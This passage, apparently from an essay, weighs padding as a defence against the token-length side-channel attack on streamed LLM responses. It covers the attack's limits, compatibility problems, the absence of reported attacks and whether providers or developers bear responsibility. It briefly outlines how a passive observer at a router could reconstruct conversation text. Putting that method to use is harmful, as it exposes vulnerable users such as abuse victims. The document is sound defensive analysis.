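*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) calls constant-rate schemes such as BuFLO impractical because of their overhead, which is a good reason not to demand perfect protection from every provider. But padding uses much less bandwidth. OpenAI's padding field adds only about 6 gigabytes to a million answers of 250 tokens each.

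A stronger objection is that lightweight defences may not achieve much. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* also reports that recent classifiers reach more than 90% accuracy against two of these for website traffic, WTF-PAD and FRONT. Padding on Azure lowered McDonald and Bar Or's score only slightly. Padding is still worth having because it makes text harder to reconstruct, even if an observer can guess the topic.

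*Compatibility.* Mistral warned customers that the new field in its responses might break applications that accept only the fields they know, although its official library would keep working. Docs.rs' *async-openai 0.36.0*, which documents a Rust library, notes that some services modelled on OpenAI's API, such as NVIDIA NIM, reject requests containing fields they don't know. The library therefore leaves out the padding option unless a developer sets it. A provider that pads by default avoids the problem with requests, because its customers don't have to send an option. It can avoid breaking applications that read its responses by announcing the field in advance, or by padding at a lower layer that the application never sees.

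The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are unlikely. In March 2024, Cloudflare said it had seen no malicious use of the token-length attack, only the researchers' own tests. McDonald and Bar Or describe no real attacks, and neither do Pouryousef and colleagues in their 2026 benchmark. However, somebody who records traffic at a router or an internet provider sends nothing to the model's servers, so the company running them has no way to notice. The company might notice an attacker collecting training data, but thousands of automated questions can look like ordinary testing.

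The lack of reported cases is a reason to put cheap fixes first. A hospital with unprotected patient records and an unpadded stream should secure the records before it pays for constant-rate traffic. It can keep a default padding field switched on in the meantime, since doing so takes no money or time away from securing the records.

### Who should bear the duty

Microsoft calls the leak "primarily an issue for AI providers to address", and Cloudflare accepted responsibility because it handles the requests to its hosted models. One change on a provider's servers can protect every customer, including those who don't know about side channels.

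Users can do little to protect themselves. Microsoft suggests that they avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, choose protected providers, turn off streaming and keep up with security practices. For someone who lives with a violent partner, the untrusted network may be the one at home, and avoiding the topic would mean not asking for help. Visitors to the legal-advice site can't choose its provider or turn off its streaming, because the site's developers make those decisions.

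Those developers have duties of their own because they know, and the provider doesn't, that one conversation in five concerns abuse and that many users share a router with the person they fear. They also control the downstream link, which the provider's padding doesn't cover.

Padding by default, with an option to turn it off, divides responsibility sensibly between provider and customer. A company that uses a private link may have good reason to turn padding off, but it also makes that choice for users who will never know about it. The company should therefore treat the change as a security decision and name a person responsible for it.

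Customers can't make an informed choice if providers keep their decisions about fixes secret. McDonald and Bar Or chose not to name the providers that declined to fix the problem. Naming them would have helped customers avoid exposed services, but it would also have shown attackers which services to target. The paper does include scores for all the models tested and a list of providers with fixes. An attacker could compare the two to pick likely targets, while a customer still can't tell whether an unlisted provider refused, never answered or fixed the problem later. Providers could resolve this by publishing what they pad, on which endpoints, and when they last tested it.
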